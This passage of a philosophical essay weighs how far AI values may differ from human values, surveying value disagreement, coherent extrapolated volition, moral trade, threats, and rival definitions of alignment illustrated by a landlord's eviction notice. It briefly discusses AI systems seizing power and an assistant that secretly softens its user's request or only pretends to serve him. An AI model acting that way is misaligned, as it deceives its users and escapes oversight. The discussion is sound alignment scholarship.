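If the phrase means what individuals pursue, such as wealth, status and happiness for themselves and their families, each person has their own values. If it means the rules that let people live together, such as the bans on murder and theft, people share them, but they may not be a narrow target, because many very different civilizations could arrive at similar rules. If it means culture, including language and taste, a change might be sad but not catastrophic.

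This is a good reason to distrust arguments that move between meanings, but rules against murder and theft protect people less than they seem to. A rule against killing persons protects Nora only if the AI counts her as a person, and people in societies with strict laws against murder kill animals every day. One reply is that AI systems learn from human writing and will work within legal systems that already treat humans as persons. This makes it plausible, but not certain, that they would inherit the rules.

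The objection also leaves out requirements that people share. People who disagree about almost everything else may still agree that a good future has to contain conscious beings who enjoy their lives. *Value is Fragile* relies mainly on requirements like this one, which an AI's goals could easily omit.

### The risk from differences among humans

If V is low, people have reason to fear each other as well as AI. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (2024), written mainly by Grace, develops this into a separate argument. People who broadly agree about what is good in the present world might, with much more power, want futures that others would consider catastrophic. AI may give some people that power, and they could then cause what most others would regard as a catastrophe, even if the AI did exactly what they wanted.

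For example, a utilitarian and a Christian might both work to reduce poverty. With far more control, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient systems for producing pleasure, and the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each might regard the other's future as a radical loss. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through San Francisco. A passenger crossing the city can take any of them, but after the shared track the lines separate and end on opposite sides of the map.

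Surveys and paid experiments can't easily test this comparison, because their participants judge everyday norms or divide small sums. People's preferences would still be similar in those situations, even if they diverged when people had far more power. People's agreement that benevolence matters more than power therefore doesn't show what they would do with enormous power.

Even compatible goals can conflict when resources are scarce. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes would satisfy both. But if there isn't enough energy to finish both projects, each person has a reason to take energy from the other.

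AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) lists two objections. The first is that human values might be similar enough, possibly after a lot of reflection. The second is that the argument applies to anything that empowers humans, so it doesn't show that AI is unusually dangerous. The second objection seems right if AI empowers everyone about equally. But a technology that let one company or government overrule everyone else would be different from one that made everybody twice as productive, because the risk depends on how evenly power is spread as well as on how much people disagree.

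An AI that perfectly obeyed one person would in effect have that person's values, so it would be within the human region whatever that person wanted. If V is 0.01, solving the technical alignment problem this way could still leave almost everyone with almost nothing.

### Distance between values and loss of value

Grace's argument is about the distance between sets of values, but Nora cares about how much she would lose. Suppose Nora wants as much happiness as possible that someone actually feels, while Omar wants as much happy behaviour as possible and doesn't care whether anyone feels anything. They would agree about nearly every situation that involves humans, because people who act happy usually feel happy.

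Now suppose that unfeeling machines could produce ten times as much happy behaviour as conscious beings from the same energy. Omar's ideal future would be full of these machines and worth 0 to Nora. Nora's ideal future would be worth 0.1 to Omar. The distance between them is the same in both directions, but Nora would lose more in Omar's ideal future than he would in hers.

Large differences can also be harmless. A ruler might share none of Nora's beliefs but want only a palace and a quiet life, and leave everyone else alone. Nora might prefer this ruler to Omar, even though she agrees with Omar about nearly everything. Correlations between value surveys and agreement rates between raters measure a kind of distance, but they can't be converted into V without knowing what people would do with complete control.

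### One ruler compared with many people

V compares rule by an AI with rule by one other person, but nobody rules the world now. Laws, elections and other people's power limit how far anyone can act on their values. Carlsmith argues that people get along partly because they don't have to find out what each of them would do as a superintelligent dictator. On this view, alignment is partly a problem about the balance of power.

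In the earlier case of the 100 people in the dementia example, the 55 who prefer the truth care mainly about avoiding a lie and value talking around the death at 0.9, while the truth is worth nothing to the other 45. If a ruler picked at random from the 100 imposed their favorite answer, the average worth would be 0.73. If each side could block any answer it valued at less than half, only talking around the death would remain, and the average worth would be 0.945. An AI only as good as the random ruler would therefore be a poor replacement for an arrangement in which each side can block the other.

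Carlsmith acknowledges that AI could also upset the balance of power. Having several powerful AI systems instead of one would not necessarily help. If one wanted paperclips, another staples and a third thumbtacks, they might reach a peaceful settlement that left nothing for humans. He concludes that whoever cares about good outcomes needs enough power to protect those outcomes, though not complete control.

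A reader commenting on the essay points out that adding beings with different values isn't always a loss. Population growth constantly adds people with different values and reduces each person's share of power, but few people would be better off with a tenth of the population. The commenter thinks that AI systems of roughly human ability could be similar, unless they were warlike or allied against humans.

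The acceptable difference between an AI's values and ours may also be larger if the AI isn't meant to rule. Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), accepts for the sake of argument that an AI that pursues long-term goals extremely hard needs to have exactly the right ones. But he thinks developers should aim for systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power. Such a system would use its concept of honesty mainly to rule out dishonest actions, rather than to maximize honesty. Two people might disagree about what counts as honest in bizarre hypothetical cases, yet both could be trustworthy in every situation they are likely to face. Similarly, recognizing a cat takes a less precise concept than creating the most catlike image possible.

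An AI that refuses to lie might still find a way to take power without technically lying, and if its concept of honesty is alien, its behaviour in new situations is harder to predict. Carlsmith considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems to turn down power if their drives are strange. But he makes a good case that an assistant's values need not be as exact as a ruler's.

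### Meeting the standard with a bad outcome

An AI can meet Grace's standard and still be bad for nearly everyone, because the standard compares the AI with other people, and some of them would be terrible rulers. If each of 100 people valued rule by any of the others at 0.1, V would be 0.1 for everybody. An AI that copied one person's values would meet the standard for the other 99, even if all 100 valued another available future at 0.8.

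The standard is also harder to apply when a population is divided. Suppose 60 people belong to one group and 40 to another. Each person values a future under someone from their own group at 0.9 and a future under someone from the other group at 0.1. V is about 0.58 for each of the 60 and 0.42 for each of the 40.

An AI with the values of someone in the smaller group would be within the human region, but the 60 people in the larger group would value the future it produced at only 0.1. If the AI instead had the values of someone in the larger group, the other 40 people would value its future at 0.1. Neither future reaches V for everyone, so no AI that copied a single person could be within the tolerance of all 100. An AI that produced a future both groups valued at 0.6 would be within everyone's tolerance, even if that future was nobody's ideal.

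## Whether reflection or bargaining would reduce the disagreement

A population with two opposed sets of values could reach a future that everyone accepts if people came to agree after learning more and thinking for longer, or if they went on disagreeing but struck a bargain. Bargaining looks more promising because it needs much less agreement, but people who can bargain can also make threats.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

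The best-known proposal for basing an AI's goals on reflection is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Yudkowsky imagines a man, Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is actually in box B. Fred has chosen box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition.

A superintelligent AI would work out people's volitions on much harder questions. It would predict what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. To see how the third condition matters, suppose Fred wants to kill a man he hates, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition, because the person he hopes to become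 would be horrified by it.

"Coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree and no strong opposition remains. This depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if people would probably treasure cheesecake after a very long extrapolation, for reasons we can't understand now, the AI shouldn't push cheesecake on anyone today, but it probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

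Yudkowsky meant the rule for humanity's future, but the dementia example shows how it would work in a single conversation. Suppose the 100 people keep their rankings after reflection, so that 55 still rank the answers A (truth), B (talking around it), C (lie) and 45 still rank them B, C, A. Everyone prefers B to C, so their wishes cohere against lying when talking around the death is possible. But 55 people clearly prefer A to B and 45 just as clearly prefer B to A, so the AI has no coherent wish to act on when choosing between those two.

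In such cases Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave the options open until people decide for themselves. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should shut down safely. He accepts that there may be nothing humanity wants in this sense, and insists that programmers must not force an answer. He would let them try a few other reasonable definitions of "want", such as one that extrapolates further, as long as someone checks the result.

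Coherent extrapolated volition therefore doesn't require people to agree about everything. It might only provide what Yudkowsky calls "emergency first aid", by preventing disasters that nearly everyone would want to prevent. But it doesn't guarantee that minorities will be safe. If 80% of people remained selfish after reflection, they might let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, or they might exclude the other 20% from the process. Yudkowsky considers this a real possibility but still refuses to build in a list of rights, because he thinks that would replace humanity's judgment with the programmers'. As a safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off.

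He also called the essay obsolete within days of writing it. In particular, he came to doubt his rules about how much agreement the AI needs, because they might stop people from replacing the programmers' first design with a better one.

### The case for convergence

Yudkowsky expects reflection to remove many disagreements, because they come from factual mistakes, poor reasoning, or impulses that people wish they didn't have. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, describes two people who disagree about legalizing euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, so better evidence could settle their dispute.

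Yudkowsky adds that hatred tends to cancel out because hostile groups hate each other, while goodwill toward everyone, like Gandhi's, adds to the goodwill of others. This is a plausible reason to expect kinder wishes to prevail, but kind people can still disagree about what is kind, as two people who both love the mother can disagree about lying to her.

Because people share a biology, they begin their reflection close together compared with all the minds that could exist. Yudkowsky thinks human psychology contains hundreds of drives, and that we share our emotions so thoroughly that we take them for granted when we argue about morality.

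If there are moral truths, they could bring people's views closer still. The arguments for the correct view might be stronger than those for its rivals, so that careful thinkers would come to accept it wherever they started. Or having a good experience might incline a person to recognize that it is good. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that human brains may be so badly suited to philosophy that even our best philosophers do it poorly. If so, superintelligent advisers might resolve questions that we have been unable to.

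Moorhouse and MacAskill aren't persuaded that the spread of liberal and democratic values over the last few centuries shows that convergence has already begun, partly because anyone with modern values will naturally judge that history has moved in the right direction. They also think the trend could have depended on who industrialized first or who won the Second World War. The trend is also far from uniform, since national averages have moved apart on most of the questions the World Values Survey has repeated.

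### The case against convergence

People have done very little moral reflection so far, so even if their views are close now, they may move apart with more reflection. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people walking from the same spot, who must still be close together after 10 metres but could be far apart after 100 miles. If their directions differ by 10 degrees, the gap between them grows from less than 2 metres to about 17 miles.

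The comparison assumes that people are walking across a plain. If they were walking down into a valley, those who started on opposite sides would meet at the bottom. So the dispute is largely about whether anything pulls reflective people toward the same values, as a slope would.

Events often correct mistaken factual beliefs, as when a bridge falls down because the engineer had the wrong theory. It is harder to see what would correct a mistaken value. Someone who lies to the mother may see her calm down and conclude that the lie was right, while someone who tells her the truth may see her grieve and conclude that respect for her was worth it. Both could predict her reactions perfectly and never discover that their values were mistaken.

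The order in which people reflect could matter too. Suppose the truth always makes the mother grieve, and someone is drawn to three rules: never deceive her, never cause her avoidable grief, and always answer her question directly. Any two of these are compatible, but all three are not. A person who becomes convinced of two rules first, and then gives up whatever conflicts with them, will end up with one of three answers:

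| Rules accepted first | Rule given up | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| No deception, direct answers | No avoidable grief | A (truth) |
| No deception, no avoidable grief | Direct answers | B (talking around it) |
| No avoidable grief, direct answers | No deception | C (lie) |

Three people with the same starting values could therefore each reach a consistent view and still disagree. A better method would compare all the rules before giving any up, but people would then need to agree on how to weigh them. Moorhouse and MacAskill list similar choices, such as how much to trust intuitions over simple theories and how far to move from one's original views. Yudkowsky accepts that different definitions of volition might lead to different stable results.

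Even people who adopted the same moral theory could want different futures. Two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what happiness is, which kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including many that no human has ever had. Moorhouse and MacAskill think there are so many possible answers that shared human preferences are very unlikely to lead two people to the same ones.

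This is a demanding standard. They ask whether people would agree closely enough to achieve most of the value the future could hold, and they assume that few futures would achieve this. Reflection might not produce enough agreement to meet this standard, but it could still resolve many ordinary disputes.

Some present agreement may also be shallower than it looks. Health is useful for almost any goal, so people who value only pleasure and people who value only satisfied preferences can both support curing diseases. Other agreement comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop. Its president announced a revelation against the practice in 1890, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

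Moral truth also wouldn't be enough to bring people into agreement if they didn't care about it. Someone might buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after long reflection, they would give the money to strangers instead. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate people, everyone could learn the truth and ignore it, but if moral beliefs do motivate them, people might avoid learning a truth that would demand too much of them.

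Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that humans would converge with each other but not with AI systems or aliens, because anything powerful enough to bring all humans to the same precise values, such as an overwhelmingly good argument, should work on other minds too. This removes one objection to the argument that an AI need be no closer to us than we are to each other, which is that human differences are temporary and an AI's are permanent. But looser agreement, such as a shared horror of torture, could still depend on human biology.

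### Philosophers as a test of reflection

Philosophers have spent longer thinking about ethics than most people, and they still divide into utilitarians, Kantians, virtue ethicists and others. In 2009, Bourget and Chalmers asked 931 philosophers in 99 departments about 30 philosophical questions (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). Their follow-up put 100 questions to 1,785 English-speaking philosophers and tracked how views had changed since 2009 (*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*). The respondents came mainly from North America, Europe and Australasia (Daily Nous, *What Philosophers Believe*). They probably share more education and culture than a random sample of humanity would, which makes their disagreements more striking.

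Still, philosophers are an imperfect test of whether reflection reduces disagreement. Surveys of them concentrate on questions that remain open, and a philosopher can build a career on disagreeing with others. Philosophers' disagreements show that expertise and years of argument don't reliably produce agreement, just as an hour of mediated discussion brought groups of British participants only slightly closer together. But Yudkowsky imagines people with much better minds and far more time to think than a human lifetime allows, and this evidence doesn't show what they would conclude.

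### Dividing resources

People who never agree might still do well by dividing the available resources. How well each person does depends on how much they gain from additional resources. Suppose Iris's satisfaction grows with the square root of her resources, so each addition matters less than the one before. Leo's satisfaction grows linearly, so twice the resources give him twice the satisfaction. The table shows how much of their maximum satisfaction each would get from various shares of all resources.

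| Share of all resources | Iris (square root) | Leo (linear) |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 32% | 10% |
| One third | 58% | 33% |
| Half | 71% | 50% |
| Two thirds | 82% | 67% |

If Iris and Leo fought over everything and each had an even chance of winning it all, each would get 50% of their maximum on average. If they agreed that Iris would take a third and Leo two thirds, she would get 58% of her maximum and he would get 67% of his. Two people like Iris would each get 71% by splitting everything equally.

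Two people like Leo have less to gain from compromise, because no split can give both of them more than the 50% each could expect from an even fight. Compromise would still help them if fighting wasted resources. If a fight destroyed a fifth of them, each person could expect only 40%, while an equal split would give each 50%.

Future wealth may make more people resemble Leo. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the hopeful argument that very rich people will eventually spend most of their money on others, because selfish wants are easier to satisfy than altruistic ones. They see today's billionaires as weak evidence against it. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Some selfish wants may also have no natural limit, such as a wish to own as many galaxies as possible. People will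 bargain over these wants once their other wants are satisfied.

### Moral trade

People can also gain from a bargain because their moral views differ. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who cares most about animals, and Paul, who eats meat and cares most about poverty. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Both think the deal makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's moral views.

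Trade can even help people with directly opposed aims. In Ord's second example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would cancel out. Both like the charity Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead.

To quantify the gain, suppose each donor thinks a dollar for Oxfam does 30% as much good as a dollar for their own campaign, and that a dollar for the opposing campaign cancels a dollar for their own. The table shows what each combination is worth to Rebecca, in dollars given to gun rights.

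| | Christopher funds gun control | Christopher funds Oxfam |
|---|---|---|
| **Rebecca funds gun rights** | $0 | $1,300 |
| **Rebecca funds Oxfam** | −$700 | $600 |

The deal is worth $600 to Rebecca by her standards and, by the same reasoning, $600 to Christopher by his. Both would still gain from it if each thought their own campaign was twice as effective as the other's, because the original plan would then be worth only $500 to each of them.

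But whatever Christopher does, Rebecca is $700 better off by her own standards if she secretly funds gun rights, and he has the same temptation. Ord therefore considers trust the main practical obstacle. People can show each other receipts, or deposit money that they lose if they cheat. Checking what someone would have done without the deal is harder. If Paul was about to give up meat anyway, Victoria gets nothing in return. Offers of payment could also encourage people to start eating meat so that others will pay them to stop.

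Thousands of people have offered to make such trades. During the 2000 US presential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones to swap votes. The swaps would give Gore votes where they might decide the result, without reducing Nader's national total. A US appeals court later ruled that such swaps were legal. In 2012 another site, Repledge, planned to pair donations to the Republicans and the Democrats and send the money to charity instead. It closed before any trades happened, probably because of unresolved questions about election law.

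The dementia example leaves room for a trade too. Suppose the user can't bear anyone lying to her mother, while her brother sees nothing wrong with a comforting lie and badly wants his weekends free. He could agree to stop lying if she took on more of the weekend visits. They would still disagree about lying but no longer be in conflict over it. Their mother, though, has no part in the bargain, and Ord acknowledges that a moral trade is only sure to improve things in the view of the people who make it.

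### Partial agreement and trade on a large scale

Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade is the most likely route to a "mostly-great future", one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. It might be enough for some people, perhaps a small minority, to find the right moral view and want to act on it, because they could trade with people who never came to share it.

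In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill imagines environmentalists who want to preserve nature and utilitarians who want to spread joy as widely as possible. Suppose the environmentalists place 90% of the value on Earth and 10% on distant galaxies, while the utilitarians place 1% on Earth and 99% on the galaxies. If each group controlled half of both, each would get 50% of what it wanted. If the environmentalists took Earth and the utilitarians took the galaxies, they would get 90% and 99%. Both groups gain from this division even if their preferences are linear, because they value Earth and the galaxies in different proportions.

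Two groups can also share the same resources if one use satisfies both. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create a society of blissful, wise beings. But similar values sometimes leave less room for a deal. Two people who want to devote everything to worshipping different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. How much people disagree is therefore a poor guide to how well they could compromise.

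The hardest case is when many groups have linear preferences and want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if one person in 1,000 is altruistic, altruists will make up about 1% of people with linear preferences. If resources were split equally within that group and no useful trades were available, the altruists would control only about 1% of the group's resources.

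The result of bargaining also depends on who has power before it starts. If a few people control everything, there may be nobody to bargain for the right moral view. Majority rule could also block good trades, for example by banning something that only a minority values. Those with the most at stake may be unable to bargain at all. People slaughter about 200 million chickens a day, and chickens have nothing to offer in exchange for better treatment, so they depend on people who care about them and have something to trade.

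### Threats

People who are willing to pay for what they value can become targets of extortion. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. If he pays, he has less to spend on what he values, and if he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. In either case, he would probably prefer a world without Alice.

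Other people can find it hard to tell a trade from a threat. Suppose a brother agrees to stop lying to his mother if his sister gives him free weekends in return. He is trading if he would otherwise have lied because he thought it was kind, but he is extorting her if he started lying only because he knew she would reward him for stopping. To tell which, she would need to know what he would have done if she hadn't cared, and people making an honest moral trade find the same thing hard to verify.

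Even rare threats could do enormous damage. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, supposes that people devote 1% of all resources to carrying out threats. If the other 99% does as much good as possible, and the harm counts w times as heavily as the same amount of good, the value of the future as a share of the maximum is

$$0.99 - 0.01\,w$$

With a w of 1, the future still has 98% of the maximum value. With a w of 100, its value is −1%, so an empty universe would be better. Threats can also do harm when nobody carries them out. If people with good values are less willing to make threats, they may lose most of their resources to people who are more willing.

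Laws against blackmail and extortion show that societies can prevent some threats. But MacAskill points out that existing laws don't ban everything that could be used as a threat, and that people with very different values might not agree on what to ban. He and Moorhouse suggest preventing such threats even if that requires considerable sacrifices.

MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be 5% to 10% as valuable as the best feasible one. His earlier estimate was below 1%, and he raised it in large part because partial agreement and trade are possible. The new estimate is a personal judgment about unprecedented conditions, and it depends heavily on how often people would carry out their threats.

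## Competing accounts of what alignment success means

People's interests conflict in everyday business too, and an AI system often helps only one side. Suppose a tenant loses her job and falls two months behind on her rent. Her landlord asks his AI assistant to draft a notice that demands the full amount within 14 days, offers no payment plan and warns that he will go to court to evict her if she doesn't pay. The notice is legal and everything in it is true. The landlord could afford to wait, and the tenant has no say in what the assistant writes.

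The assistant could draft the notice as asked, draft it and suggest a payment plan, or refuse. Researchers disagree about which of these would count as success because they define alignment differently. Only some of their definitions require measuring how much people disagree.

### Doing what the user intends

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave one of the narrowest definitions in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). He calls a system "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want. By this definition, an assistant that gave the wrong deadline because it misread the law would be incompetent but still aligned. An assistant that secretly softened the notice to help the tenant would be misaligned, even if most people approved.

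Following someone's intentions is different from following instructions literally. Gabriel mentions an AI system that learned to get a high score in a racing game by circling forever without finishing. If the landlord asks for "the harshest notice the law allows", he probably doesn't want one that makes a judge side with the tenant. An intent-aligned assistant should warn him about that, and if it can't tell whether he wants the money or the flat back, it should ask.

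The landlord can judge the draft notice by reading it, though he may miss a legal error. But he can't see what the assistant was trying to do, because a system that only pretended to serve him could write the same notice.

The definition also leaves out the tenant's interests. Gabriel points out that people's intentions can be irrational, misinformed or harmful, so a system that follows them perfectly may still do damage. Defenders can reply that the definition is meant to cover only the technical part of alignment, not the normative part, and that housing law would protect the tenant just as it would if the landlord had written the notice himself. This reply is weaker if assistants change how often such notices go out. With an assistant, a company with 10,000 flats could send a notice on the first day the law permits in every case, where a human manager might have phoned the tenant first.

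For a single user, this definition doesn't require measuring disagreement. But if the landlord owns the building with a sister who wants to give the tenant more time, "what the user wants" has no clear meaning until the two of them agree or adopt a rule for combining their wishes.

### Limited assistants and systems that shape the future

The definition leaves out the tenant, and how much that matters depends on what the system can do. In *Limited AGI*, Yudkowsky distinguishes two kinds of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle about as wide a range of intellectual tasks as people can. A Task AGI does jobs of limited scope, so it may need only limited resources and abilities. An autonomous AGI pursues long-term goals without waiting for orders.

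Drafting a notice is a limited job. It ends when the draft is done, the landlord can read the notice before he sends it, and a court can later correct some mistakes. If an autonomous system ran everyone's housing according to this landlord's wishes, courts and voters might be unable to overrule it. A system with that much power might need goals like those coherent extrapolated volition was meant to supply, but an assistant that drafts notices doesn't.

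Limits are hard to maintain, though. Yudkowsky warns that more power and ability would help a system with many kinds of tasks, so designers would have to stop it from seeking them in every part of its work. A system can also often derive a specific ability from more general ones, which makes it hard to forbid only the dangerous abilities. Even if the limits hold, whoever gives orders to an obedient system still faces the temptation to misuse it.

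AI assistants with limited jobs can also have a large combined effect. If every landlord's assistant sends the harshest lawful notice, together they could change how renting works across a whole city, even though none has much power alone.

### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel wants the tenant's side to count, and he asks how people could fairly choose principles for AI while keeping their different values. He doesn't think the answer is to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, he argues that even someone who had found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning, so an AI system based on it would impose one group's values on the rest.

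One possibility is an "overlapping consensus", in which people accept the same principle for different reasons. Someone who thinks human life is sacred and someone who wants to minimize suffering may both agree that nobody should lose their home without a hearing. Gabriel considers human rights a promising source of such principles because they have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But most of the support is for rights against harm, such as protection from violence. These rights leave many decisions open, and the notice doesn't violate them. A right to shelter would help the tenant, but such rights have much less support in practice.

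As in the public consultations, agreement on a principle can hide disagreement about what it requires. Gabriel cites Jobin and colleagues' review of 84 documents on AI ethics. The documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed over how to interpret and apply them. The landlord and the tenant could both demand fairness, but he might mean that every tenant who misses two payments gets the same notice, while she might mean that losing a job should make a difference. Gabriel concludes that it may be too early to speak of a consensus on AI. A real one would have to include people from different cultures, give concrete guidance, and keep their support once they had seen the principles in practice.

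In Rawls's "veil of ignorance", people imagine choosing principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society, so nobody can favor themselves. This method doesn't rely on existing agreement. Gabriel thinks people would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, under some human control. They might even insist that it do the most for those who are worst off. Someone who might turn out to be the tenant would probably want the assistant to at least suggest a payment plan. But a rule that made notices hard to send could lead landlords to turn away people with insecure jobs, so it isn't obvious which rule is best for the worst off. Experiments can't check the answer directly, because participants still know who they are.

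Gabriel also considers combining people's views by an aggregation rule, which runs into the difficulties that social choice theorems describe.

Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), object to both intent alignment and the common aim of making AI "helpful, honest and harmless". They argue that neither gives enough guidance when a system affects several parties, or takes seriously the need to justify the system's behaviour to them. They propose that AI should follow principles that result from a fair process. By this standard, the assistant could fail even if the landlord was delighted with an honest, helpful notice, because nobody could justify the principles behind it to the tenant. She wouldn't have to like the notice, but she would need a reason to accept how people had chosen those principles.

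Outsiders could check who took part in the process and whether they had a real say, but it is harder to check whether a particular notice follows from the principles. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters to judges, who also have to apply abstract principles that sometimes conflict, and argues that current methods give raters too much unexamined discretion. If the principles include helping the user and preventing distress, for example, raters who put helping the user first will prefer the harsh notice and those with the opposite priority won't. The paper warns that when such discretion goes unexamined, stated principles can become "alignment-washing", giving people a false sense that a system is ethical.

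### Whether a fair process only moves the disagreement

People who disagree about the notice may also disagree about who should write the rules for it. Suppose a town has 900 tenants and 100 landlords. If everyone has one vote, landlords have 10% of the votes. If a panel gives each group half the seats, each landlord has nine times as much representation as each tenant. People could defend either arrangement as fair, but tenants have a reason to favor the vote and landlords have a reason to favor the panel.

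*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* looks for a fair procedure when people have different values and claims of different strengths. Drawing on a theory by John Broome, it argues that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. This seems better than ignoring how much each person has at stake. But the landlord and the tenant disagree about whose claim is stronger, because he thinks her promise to pay rent gives him the stronger claim and she thinks her need for a home outweighs it.

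Letting experts decide raises the question of who chooses them. Baum and Steingrüber (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, conclude that democratic procedures are harder to defend than people usually think, but that relying only on experts is also inadequate. They favor combining expert judgment and public participation with institutional safeguards.

Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that when reasonable people disagree, crowdsourcing, RLHF and Constitutional AI all fail to give enough reason to think an AI system's controversial answers are right, or to make those answers politically legitimate.

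Supporters of fair processes can accept that no process is neutral and still argue that disagreement about processes is easier to live with than disagreement about results. Landlords and tenants who can't agree on when eviction is justified may still accept the same courts. A process also covers many future cases, so people know less about which side they will be on. A landlord's daughter, for example, may become a tenant. This is a good defense if people agree more about processes than about results, which researchers could measure. If they don't, the choice of process becomes another source of conflict.

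### Norms for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and others (2024) proposed that AI systems follow norms suited to their social roles instead of trying to match preferences. In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) call this a "contractualist" proposal, in which everyone with a stake negotiates the norms.

People expect a landlord's lawyer to write a firm letter but not to invent a court date, and they expect a mediator to treat both sides evenly. An assistant acting as the lawyer could therefore succeed by writing a firm letter that would be a failure if it were acting as the mediator. Courts and professional bodies already check how human lawyers behave, and similar bodies could inspect what an assistant writes.

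But a general-purpose assistant has no settled role. It might draft a landlord's notice and later help the tenant answer it. Existing norms can also be unjust, and Kazeev and Phan object that if people with harmful values negotiate new norms, the procedure may endorse those values. A supporter could answer that the worst norms are hard to defend to the people they would harm. That helps only if those people take part in the negotiations and have the power to refuse.

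### Personal tailoring and peaceful coexistence

Kirk, who led the PRISM study, and other researchers have proposed that people should be able to tailor an AI system to themselves within limits that society sets. One landlord could then have a blunt assistant and another a gentle one, as long as both assistants followed the shared rules. Users could check whether their assistant suits them, and a regulator could check whether it stays within the limits.

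The advantage is that people have fewer questions to settle together. But when a landlord chooses the tone of a letter to a tenant, the choice affects the tenant too, so people would still have to settle whether the limits should allow a harsh tone.

In 2025, Leibo and others suggested the more modest goal of people coexisting without agreeing on values. The landlord and the tenant might never agree on how much patience he owes her, but both could still accept a way of handling the dispute, such as a hearing before any eviction. Another city could handle it differently. Officials could check how well this works by counting complaints, evictions and violent confrontations.

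A low count can be misleading, because a tenant who expects to lose may leave quietly. Any bargain she makes will also reflect how little power she has. Supporters can reply that coexistence is a minimum, and that waiting for people to agree on values could take forever. But even the minimum depends on some shared values, since landlords have to accept going to court instead of changing the locks.

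### Accuracy, honesty and competence before preferences

Kazeev and Phan think human preferences are the wrong target even where people agree. Raters reward answers that agree with them, and majorities can hold values that damage their own societies. Kazeev and Phan propose a "floor" that no preference can override, and preferences matter only above it. A system should be as competent as possible, judged by results rather than approval, while staying accurate, honest and within the law. If it can't help without breaking one of these constraints, it should refuse.

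Kazeev and Phan cite the World Values Survey, in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe on the job is never justifiable. This suggests that many people tolerate bribery. They also cite a survey in which 68% of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. This is weaker evidence, because people can believe that and still despise bribery.

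Behaviour and belief can differ widely. According to UNICEF figures, about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A system that learned its values from what parents do could approve of violent discipline more than parents do.

What counts as competent help with the notice depends on the landlord's goal. If he wants his money, a payment plan might recover more than a threat, and a competent assistant should tell him so even if he would rather hear that he is right to be tough. An honest assistant would not invent a court date. It also would not try to protect the tenant by falsely telling the landlord that the notice is illegal, because Kazeev and Phan forbid well-meant lies as well as flattering ones. A lawyer could check the notice against the law, and researchers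 could compare the assistant's predictions with what happened.

Kazeev and Phan explain that respecting the law doesn't require carrying out every lawful request, so the assistant could either write the harsh notice or decline and still meet the floor. They place questions that no external benchmark can answer in a wide band of "legitimate value tradeoffs", where they say AI should present the range of reasonable views. The dispute between the landlord and the tenant seems to belong there.

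Critics also object that the floor reflects Western values. Kazeev and Phan accept that their defense of it belongs to a particular tradition, but reply that accuracy depends on reality and competence on results, whatever a population prefers. This is a good reply to someone who doubts that accuracy can be tested objectively, but it doesn't show that accuracy should come before everything else. People who would lie to the mother with dementia know that her husband isn't at work, but they think sparing her distress matters more.

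Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give a different reason for rejecting preferences as a fixed target, which is that AI systems help form them. They describe layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values. The landlord may want the tenant out tonight because he is angry, but he may also want a steady income and think of himself as a decent man. An assistant that immediately writes a fierce notice may feed his anger, while one that first asks about a payment plan may calm him.

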